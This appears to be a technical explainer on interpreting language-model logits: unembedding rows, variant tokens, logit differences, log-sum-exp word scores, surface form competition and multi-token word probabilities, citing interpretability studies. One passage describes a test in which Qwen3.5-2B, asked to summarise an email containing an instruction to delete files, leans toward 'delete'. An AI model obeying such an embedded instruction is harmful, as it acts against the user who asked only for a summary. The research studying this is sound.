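Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this kind of reading to all of a model's weights, mainly in GPT-2 medium, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. They kept only the highest-scoring tokens because a sorted list of 50,000 is too long to read.

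Researchers now interpret features this way too. A feature is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a large set. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) treats a feature's top 20 tokens as a faithful explanation of its role. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) generates a written description from such tokens and compares lists from the unembedding matrix with lists from the input embeddings. The two lists can differ in an untied model.

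Some features have no informative token list. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can affect where later positions attend without aligning with any recognisable token.

### Word part and form part

As in the section on fixed offsets, a variant's row is the sum of a word part u_b (the row of the base form), a form part o_t and a remainder r. If a component adds d to the hidden state, the logit of the variant changes by

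Δz = u_b · d + o_t · d + r · d

while the logit of the base form changes by u_b · d alone.

The table shows three invented components, with all remainders set to zero. None of them affects the word part of "cat".

| Effect through the word part of "dog" | Effect through the capital offset | ␣dog | ␣Dog | ␣cat | ␣Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
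| 0 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

The component in the second row promotes the word "dog" as strongly as the one in the first, but it also suppresses capitalization. A researcher who tracks only " Dog" would see no change in its logit and miss the effect on the word. Such a component would be useful in the middle of a sentence, where the lowercase form is correct.

The component in the third row raises the logit of every capitalised word by 1.5, as a component that detects the start of a sentence might. A researcher who tracks only " Dog" would see the same rise as in the first row and could wrongly conclude that the component promotes dogs in particular.

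Contributions from different features can also cancel in a real model. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on unembedding rows to split each row into the mean row, a weighted sum of shared features and a remainder. For the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", they broke down the difference between the logits of "verify" and "assume" in Qwen3.5-2B by layer and feature. In the last layer, features for verifying and checking added 3.5 to the difference, but other features, including those for "assume" and related verbs, offset most of this, so the layer added only 0.7 in total.

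The opposing features in that example concern other words, not capitals or spaces. None of the studies discussed here counts how often the part of a logit due to the token's form masks the part due to the word, or could be mistaken for it.

### What a difference between two logits cancels

A change in one token's raw logit is hard to interpret, even setting aside the word's other variants, because the softmax cancels any change that all logits share. If a component raises the logit of " dog" by 2 and every other token's logit by 3, " dog" becomes less likely.

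Subtracting the average logit of the vocabulary removes this shared movement, but most of the capital offset stays in the score of " Dog". A comparison token of the same form removes both. For the three components above, the differences are:

| Component | ␣Dog minus ␣Cat | ␣Dog minus ␣dog |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes "dog" in any form | +1.5 | 0 |
| Promotes "dog", opposes capitals | +1.5 | −1.5 |
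| Favours capitals only | 0 | +1.5 |

Subtracting one word from another in the same form cancels the form part and leaves the difference between the word parts. Subtracting one form of a word from another leaves the difference between the form parts. Together, the two differences correctly identify all three components.

Both kinds of comparison are common in research. For example, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses some prompts that should be completed with one of two names, such as "Jane" or "Lisa", and others that should be completed with one of two forms of a verb, such as "are" or "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". All answers are single tokens with a leading space. If "are" has a higher logit than "is", the model gives the plural a higher probability than the singular, but both could still be very unlikely.

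Subtracting a comparison word's logit also removes any effect it shares with the target. A component that promotes animals in general would raise " dog" and " cat" equally, leaving their difference unchanged, but it would increase the difference between " dog" and " table". A difference can also rise because the comparison word's logit falls. For both reasons, two or three comparison words are safer than one.

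The form part does not always cancel completely either. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He and colleagues plotted the main features behind two differences, "bug" minus "insect" and "bug" minus "error". All three words are lowercase, yet 3 of the 11 plotted features concerned form, such as single capital letters. The exact features depend on how the autoencoder was trained, so this only suggests that two words in the same form can have somewhat different form parts. In the notation used here, these differences in form belong to the remainders.

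Even short remainders can matter, as "eyes" and "mouths" showed, but averaging over several pairs of words reduces the error they cause. Differences in row length can also distort the comparison. One analysis in *Learning to Read Out* (He et al.) kept only pairs in which the longer row was at most about 1.65 times the length of the shorter.

The rows also change during training, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. Between two checkpoints, a logit changes by

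Δz = Δh · u + h · Δu + Δh · Δu

so the change can come from the hidden state, the row or both. After 1,000 training steps, the untied model Pythia-1B preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues combined the same hidden state with the rows of the fully trained model, the preference switched to "are". The hidden state already carried the information that the subject was plural, but the early rows did not turn it into the right prediction.

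### When several variants rise together

If the unembedding rows for " dog", " Dog" and "dogs" are close, most changes to the hidden state that raise one token's logit will also raise the other two. A researcher who sees all three among the top tokens and counts each as separate evidence may therefore be overcounting.

Suppose that d is equally likely to point in any direction. The correlation between the changes in two tokens' logits is then equal to the cosine between their rows. (For logits measured against the vocabulary average, it is the centred cosine.) If n variants all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is as reliable as the average of

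n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent tokens. For five variants with a cosine of 0.5, this is 1.7 tokens, and with a cosine of 0.8 it is 1.2.

Even a random direction can produce a list of top tokens with several forms of one word. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with rows of equal length, the top token for a random direction scores about 4.4 standard deviations above average. A token whose row has a cosine of 0.5 with the top token's row has about a 4% chance of also being in the top ten, compared with 0.01% for an arbitrary token. With a cosine of 0.8, the chance is about 37%. Real changes to the hidden state are not random, and if they mostly follow directions that the variants share, the variants' logits will be more correlated than they are for random directions.

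*Sparse Readout Prism* asked Qwen3.5-2B to summarise an email that contained an instruction to delete files. The model scored "delete" 4 points above "summarize". Three features for forms of "delete", such as "deleting" and "Delete", contributed 2.9, 1.7 and 1.6 points in favour of "delete". Because these features have much the same meaning, the paper merges them into a single bar in its plot.

Disagreement between variants can be more informative than agreement. If a component raises the logit of " dog" but not " Dog", it is probably sensitive to form. If it raises both, comparing them with " cat" and " Cat" shows whether the effect is specific to the word or broader.

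### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The best evidence that a component acts on a whole group of variants comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small, a tied model. The paper found that this head mostly prevents the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already occurred. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the token's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

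McDougall and colleagues collected cases from web text in which the head attended strongly to one token, which they call the source token. They ranked all tokens by how much the head's direct contribution lowered their logits. The source token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of the cases.

In 42% of cases, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the first. The token in first place was then usually a relative of the source token. McDougall and colleagues count two tokens as "semantically related" if they are linked by any of the following:

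- capitalisation, as in "pier" and "Pier"
- a leading space
- a plural ending, as in "device" and "devices"
- a shared root, as in "drive", "driver" and "driving"
- splitting, as in " Berkeley" and "keley", because the tokenizer splits "Berkeley" without a space into "Ber" and "keley"

Despite the name, the definition is based on form and derivation. Synonyms such as "big" and "large" do not qualify.

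By this definition, the most suppressed token was related to the source token in 90% of the 42%, or about 38% of all cases. If the 78% and the 42% cover the same cases, the source token came first in only about 36%. A researcher who named the head's target from the top token alone would therefore have picked a related token about as often as the source token. In one example, the text mentioned "prisons", and the head suppressed " prison" most strongly. In another, the source token was "Wrap" and the most suppressed token was " wrapping".

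Similar rows explain part of this. When a related token came first, its average cosine with the source token was 0.520. But McDougall and colleagues add that similarity "isn't the whole story", and a short calculation supports them. If the head subtracted k times the source token's row u from the hidden state, the source token's logit would fall by k|u|². The logit of a related token with row u′ and a cosine of 0.52 would fall by 0.52 k |u| |u′|, which is larger only if u′ is more than 1.9 times as long as u.

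Differences in length may account for some cases, but the head probably also writes along directions that the forms of a word share. McDougall and colleagues suggest that it suppresses the source token and all tokens related to it. For example, the head might lower the logits of both " prison" and " prisons" by 3 through the word part, while the form part raises the plural's by 0.5. The singular would then be suppressed most, even though the plural was the source.

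The cosine of 0.520 is not a reliable estimate for variants in general, because it covers only related tokens that ranked first, and this selection favours close pairs. McDougall and colleagues also give no average for unrelated tokens to compare it with.

To study how the head detects the word it should suppress, McDougall and colleagues recalculated its attention to each token using only the part of the hidden state that lay along that token's own unembedding row. This preserved 25% of the head's effect on the predictions. The figure rose to 61% when they used the space spanned by the rows of all related tokens and also fitted a scale and a constant for every token. They made both changes together, so the study does not show how much the related tokens contributed on their own.

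These results come from one head in a small model from 2019. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the untied Pythia models, but they did not repeat the analysis of related tokens in those models.

### How recent studies group variants

Many studies now use the logits or probabilities of several forms of a word. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) applies the logit lens at each layer and adds the probabilities of forms of "yes" and "no" that differ in capitals or a leading space, including the Chinese equivalents for Qwen. *What do your logits know?* (2026) keeps the logits of all variants of "yes" and "no" as separate inputs to a probe, which can learn how to weight each one. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) goes beyond forms of a word and adds the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages, with a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

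Other papers use only the most probable form of a word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) measures how strongly a model based on Qwen3-8B predicts a secret word by taking the larger of the word's probabilities with and without a leading space. The form without a space is usually the natural one after an opening quotation mark, while the form with a space may be natural in the middle of a sentence. Always measuring the same form could therefore give a low probability for a word that the model was about to write.

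*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) reads the names of objects from models that handle both text and images. A reading counts as successful if the first token of any spelling of the name is among the ten most likely tokens. The paper excludes one pair of descriptions because the two objects' names begin with the same token.

Grouping a word's forms protects against choosing the wrong one, as with " Dog" in the component that opposes capitals. It protects less against a component that favours capitals in general, because that component still raises one member of the group. A group with more forms also has more chances to reach the top ten, so a comparison word should have the same number of forms.

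Comparing matched groups deals with both problems. The average logit of " dog" and " Dog" minus the average of " cat" and " Cat" is +1.5, +1.5 and 0 for the three components in the table, which is the correct effect on "dog" in each case. But the groups have to match exactly. One comparison in *Sparse Readout Prism* is between the average of "unknown", "Unknown", "unclear" and "not" and the names of colours. If the colour names are all lowercase, a quarter of the capital offset remains in the result.

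Grouping also matters for labelling features. He and colleagues looked for the unembedding rows in Qwen3.5-2B that line up best with the row of " bug" minus the row of " insect". Of the top 12 tokens, ten were forms of "bug", such as " Bug", "BUG" and " buggy", and the other two were " insects" and a Chinese word for insect. Words that reveal the software meaning, such as "debug" and "glitch", came just below, with about half the alignment of the top tokens. A short list can therefore consist almost entirely of forms of one word, and merging them would make room for tokens that show what the direction means.

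### From a word to a concept

Even a perfect score for a word would not measure a concept, because all senses of the word share the same unembedding rows. The logit of "bug" can be high in text about insects or software. He and colleagues could tell such senses apart by splitting the logit into the contributions of their features, a distinction that is lost when the contributions are summed. With eight features per sense, they identified the right sense of 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B with a balanced accuracy of 90%, compared with 41% when they shuffled the sense labels used to choose the features.

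The same concept can also appear at the top of the list as different words. He et al. tested this with Jacobian lenses, which map an intermediate hidden state to the last layer using the average effect of such states in a sample of text. They applied two lenses to the same hidden state in Qwen3.5-9B, taken from a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK. The lens fitted on English text ranked "London" first, while the lens fitted on Chinese text ranked the Chinese name for London first.

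In Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed for only 1% to 10%. When the English and Chinese top tokens differed, the same feature made the largest contribution to both in about 60% of cases in Ministral and 44% in Qwen. The top token is therefore weak evidence about the language in which a model represents a concept, and a low score for "London" does not show that the concept is absent.

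## Scoring a whole word instead of one token

The probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary sum to one, so raising the logit of one variant of a word lowers the probabilities of its other variants as well as those of other words. A word can therefore have the highest combined probability even if none of its tokens ranks first. This holds for both tied and untied models, because the probabilities depend only on the unembedding rows and the hidden state.

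### How variants divide probability

Suppose a prompt ends with "Animal:" and the five most likely tokens have the logits below. The probabilities ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ␣cat | 5.2 | 181.3 | 32.9% |
| ␣dog | 5.0 | 148.4 | 27.0% |
| ␣dogs | 4.6 | 99.5 | 18.1% |
| Dog | 4.2 | 66.7 | 12.1% |
| ␣Dog | 4.0 | 54.6 | 9.9% |

The top token is " cat", but the four forms of "dog" together have a probability of 67.1%. The logarithm of their summed exponentials, called the log-sum-exp, puts this total on the same scale as a logit:

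s(dog) = log(e^5.0 + e^4.6 + e^4.2 + e^4.0) = 5.91

Together, the four forms are as likely as a single token with a logit of 5.91. This is 0.71 higher than the logit of " cat", so the word "dog" is about twice as likely as the token " cat".

The comparison is not yet fair, because it leaves out the other forms of "cat". If " cats", "Cat" and " Cat" have a combined score above 5.24, "cat" is the more likely word after all.

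The four forms of "dog" have different rows, so each form's share of the word's probability changes with the context. At the start of a sentence, for example, the logit of " dog" can fall while the word as a whole becomes more likely. If the rows were identical, all four forms would have the same logit z in every context. The word's score would then always be z + log 4, and any one of the logits would be enough to compute it.

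### Sum, maximum, mean and average row

The table compares four ways to score "dog", first with the four forms above and then with a fifth form, "DOG", that has a logit of −3.

| Score | Four forms | With "DOG" added |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 5.91 | 5.91 |
| Highest logit | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Mean logit | 4.45 | 2.96 |
| Logit of the average row | 4.45 | 2.96 |

The last two scores are equal because the dot product of h with an average of rows is the average of the separate dot products. They differ only if the average row is rescaled or includes tokens of other words.

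The mean counts every form equally, however unlikely it is. Adding "DOG" lowers the mean by about 1.5, although the word's probability hardly changes. The mean is therefore a poor measure of how likely a word is. It is more useful for checking whether a component raises all forms of a word, as long as the comparison word has the same forms.

The highest logit works well when the context almost settles which form is correct. It misleads when several forms are plausible, as after "Animal:". The possible error has a limit, because for n forms

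highest logit ≤ log-sum-exp ≤ highest logit + log n

For a word with four forms, the highest logit is at most 1.39 below the log of the summed exponentials, and for a word with six forms it is at most 1.79 below. If one word's highest logit beats the highest logit of a rival with n forms by more than log n, the sum must rank the two words the same way. " cat" led " dog" by only 0.2, which is too small to guarantee that the sum also ranks it first.

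Of the four scores, only the log-sum-exp corresponds to the probability that the next token is one of the listed forms. It is misleading if the list contains the wrong tokens or is very long. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.01% each add up to 10%, which can look like a strong signal. Comparing the sum with the sum for an unrelated set of tokens of the same size and similar frequency guards against this.

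The sum also gives more weight to the forms that are more likely in the current context, just as the most likely word dominates a shared first piece. After "Animal:", the weights are 40% for " dog", 27% for " dogs", 18% for "Dog" and 15% for " Dog", while the plain average row gives each form 25%.

*Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* replaced the rows of Mistral 7B's output matrix with the centres of the LENS clusters, which are average rows, and left the input embeddings unchanged. It then fine-tuned the model, so its results don't show how well average rows work in an unchanged model. Some of the model's failures came from spelling. The query "what is a hangar" gave a high score to the cluster of "anger" and "angers", and a query about which county a town is in did the same for "count" and "COUNT". Lei and colleagues attribute many such failures to words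 being split into pieces, which averaging the rows of variants does not fix.

### Competition between surface forms

Strings with the same meaning divide probability just as capitalised and lowercase forms do. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model can also continue with "Bathtub", which is correct but not on the list, and any probability it gives to "Bathtub" reduces what is left for "Whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 rates "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

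Their correction divides an answer's probability by its prior likelihood, which is its probability after a short neutral text typical of the task:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral text)

For questions from the CommonsenseQA test, the neutral text was "? the answer is:". Suppose the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from 0.001% to 0.1% and that of "puddle" from 0.05% to 0.5%. "Puddle" is still more likely, but "whirlpool bath" scores higher because its probability rose by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for "puddle".

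This works when a listed string's share of its concept's probability is the same after the question and after the neutral text. The string's probability is the concept's probability times that share, so the share cancels and the score is the factor by which the question raised the concept's probability. Context often changes the shares of forms that differ in capitalization or spacing, so the neutral text has to require the same form as the question does.

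Holtzman and colleagues tested the method on 16 test sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on model size. The table shows accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model. The middle column is for ranking answers by their average log-probability per token, a common way to avoid penalising long answers.

| Test | Plain probability | Average per token | Corrected |
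|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction does worst where an answer's prior likelihood helps identify the right answer. In HellaSwag, for example, some wrong endings sound odd even without the context, and dividing by the prior removes this clue.

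To test whether competition caused the errors, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, which asks for causes and effects. Instead of comparing "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because", they compared how likely "the bar closed" was after each one. The scored string is then always the same, so no strings compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the scored string's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction, but left it at about −12 in the reversed direction.

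This example is convincing, but the accuracy results are less so. Reversing the questions improved plain probability scoring for four of the eight model sizes, made no difference for one and hurt three. The average gain was 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 points from applying the correction to the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain scoring does worse, but given these figures, the correction may also help in other ways. However, the reversed sentences are less natural, which could hide some of the benefit.

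### When competition cannot change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, replied with a way to measure the problem. For each answer choice ℓ, let G_ℓ be the set of all strings with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition is the probability of all the unlisted synonyms:

competition = Σ_ℓ [P(G_ℓ) − P(ℓ)]

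Calculating this directly requires every member of every set, which researchers rarely know. But all of this probability lies outside the listed choices. If M is the total probability of the choices, the competition is at most 1 − M. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second choice, the first would stay ahead as long as

1 − M < P(first choice) − P(second choice)

In an example from the paper, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" to at most 0.45, so competition cannot change the answer. In the "Animal:" example, the choices " cat" and " dog" are 6 percentage points apart and the other tokens have 40% of the probability, so competition could change the answer, and it does change it among those five tokens.

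Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, including versions of GPT-3 and Google's FLAN-T5, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Including lettered choices and one solved example in the prompt brought M close to 100% in every model. With lettered choices and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions.

However, accuracy did not always improve. On the MMLU test, the rank correlation between M and accuracy across prompts was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 but −0.84 for OPT 30B, an older model trained only to predict text. Showing models the MMLU choices without the question raised M from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy by only 6 points. Adding the question then raised M by about another 3 points and accuracy by another 12. A model mostly learns from the list of choices which strings are allowed, and uses the question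 to help find the right one.

Correcting for prior likelihood always raised accuracy when the prompt did not list the choices, but generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models when it did. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction unfairly lowers the score of an answer that fits many questions, because such an answer has a high prior.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Competition can distort the ranking when the prompt doesn't list the allowed strings. Listing them largely removes this distortion, though other errors remain. Someone who reads a hidden state usually can't list the options, because changing the prompt would change the hidden state. The bound still helps in that case, because if all untracked tokens together have less probability than the gap between the top two candidates, no choice of synonyms for those candidates can reverse their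 order.

### Which tokens to add up

Which variants to include depends on the question. To find out which animal word a model is about to output, researchers should include both " dog" and " dogs", but to test whether it is predicting a plural, they need to keep the two apart. Schäfer and colleagues define their sums with a rule that assigns every token to exactly one entry. This prevents double counting and gives every word the same kinds of variants.

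A fixed list of variants can also include tokens that would not form the word in some contexts. After "She has a", the token "dog" without a leading space would produce "adog", so it does not count as the word there, though it does after an opening quotation mark.

When the set includes ambiguous tokens such as " May", researchers can calculate the sum with and without them, and the word's probability must lie between the two results. If a word's unambiguous forms total 20% probability, its ambiguous forms 5% and a rival word 30%, the rival is more probable in both cases.

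A first token that is shared with other words can be treated the same way, but reading one more token gives a better answer, as it did for " pat" and "patrolling".

### Words of several tokens and leading spaces

The probability of a word split into several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. However, in vocabularies that attach spaces to the front of words, this product also includes the probability of longer words that begin with the same tokens. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of " mark", which a model may continue with "er" to write "marker".

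Their correction adds the probability that the word ends:

P(word) = P(pieces) × P(a new word begins after it) / P(a new word begins before it)

The denominator is needed because the text before the word could also continue with a piece that extends its last word.

For the words "walk" and "walkable", suppose the token " walk" has a probability of 10% and is followed by a new word 75% of the time, by "able" 20% of the time and by other endings 5% of the time. Suppose also that the probability that a new word begins is 98% before " walk" and 99% after "able".

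| Word | Product of the pieces | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| walk | 10% | 7.7% |
| walkable | 2% | 2.0% |

The correction requires deciding where words end. If punctuation ends a word, the tokens for full stops and for "'s" count as the start of a new word. If only spaces do, "walk." is a different word from "walk". Pimentel and Meister also assume that a model gives no probability to unusual splits of a word, such as " wal" and "k". Real models give these splits some probability, which an exact total would include.

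In the same year, Oh and Schuler (2024) described the same problem and proposed the same solution in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. They prove that uncorrected word probabilities can add up to more than one. If " mat" is certain to come next and "ron" is certain to follow it, both "mat" and "matron" get a probability of one. After "I was a", "matron" fits far better than "mat", but without the correction "mat" always gets a probability at least as high. The error then appears at the next word, where " in" and "ron" share the probability.

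Both papers tested the correction by using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, to predict how long people take to read each word. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly improved predictions on all four English datasets when they combined the results of all GPT-2 and Pythia models. Oh and Schuler found that it worsened predictions with Pythia on two of these datasets, especially for models early in training. They suspect the results differ because the two papers used different statistical models of reading times.

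In Oh and Schuler's study, the correction also reduced the slowdown that GPT-2's surprisal predicts when readers encounter sentences that mislead them about their structure. Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier studies with the correction and report that the conclusions did not change. The corrected probabilities are the right ones to use, but for most words the difference is small. The correction matters most for words that also begin longer words, and where the model expects punctuation instead of a space.

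### The space before an answer letter

Multiple-choice tests often end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. The tester can put the space after the colon in the prompt and score "D", or leave it out and score " D". In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423, each with its own unembedding row. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods in 15 models. The table shows some of the MMLU accuracies it reported.

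| Model | Space in the prompt, "D" scored | No space in the prompt, " D" scored |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |

Scoring the letter with its space improved accuracy in all 15 models, significantly in all but two. The gains were mostly small, but Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the top-ranked model. Its accuracy on the HellaSwag test rose by over 11%. For most models, the probabilities also became better estimates of how often the answers were right. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between probability and accuracy fell from 2.6 to 0.5 percentage points.

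When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the accuracy gain shrank from 2.5 to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. The two methods gave identical results when the labels were numbers instead of letters, because the tokenizer always separates the space from the number.

The difference comes partly from the hidden state, which also changes when the space is in the prompt. A separate space before a letter is unusual in training text because tokenizers normally join the two. *Mind the Gap* therefore compares two pairs of row and hidden state, so it does not show that the row for " D" represents the answer better than the row for "D". A tester can add the two probabilities only if both come from the same position.

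### Adding synonyms and other languages

Summing over a word's spellings covers only that word, but a model can express the same concept with synonyms or in another language. The table gives invented probabilities for a prompt that a model could continue in English or Spanish.

| Tokens included | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Spellings and plurals of the English word | 20% | 30% |
| Also related English words, such as "hound" or "kitty" | 32% | 33% |
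| Also the Spanish words | 40% | 34% |

"Cat" can be the more likely word even when the subject is more likely to be dogs. Synonyms tend to have less similar unembedding rows than variants of the same word do, so one token's logit is usually an even weaker guide to a concept than to a word.

Each extension requires the researcher to judge meaning. A puppy is a kind of dog, so "puppy" is not a synonym of "dog", and whether to include it depends on what the researcher wants to know. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that many tokens in a vocabulary may be partial synonyms like this.

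Other languages add more ambiguous tokens. "Chat" is French for "cat" and "pain" is French for "bread", but both are also English words. The first token of a split word can be ambiguous too. The Chinese word for "panda" begins with the character for "bear", so if the tokenizer splits the word, the probability of the token for "bear" includes the probability of "panda".

Of the multilingual studies mentioned earlier, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* could use a short fixed list because its answers were "yes" and "no", while *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* had an open vocabulary, so it needed synonyms in 13 languages and a threshold of 0.1.

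The result can depend on whether a probability threshold applies to each token or to their sum. A concept spread over fifteen forms with 6% each would fail a per-token threshold of 10%, although its total is 90%. If the threshold applies to the sum, large sets pass more easily than small ones. A comparison between two concepts therefore needs sets built by the same rule, with the same languages and similar numbers of tokens. Repeating the comparison with a narrower and a wider set shows whether the result depends on the choice of tokens.
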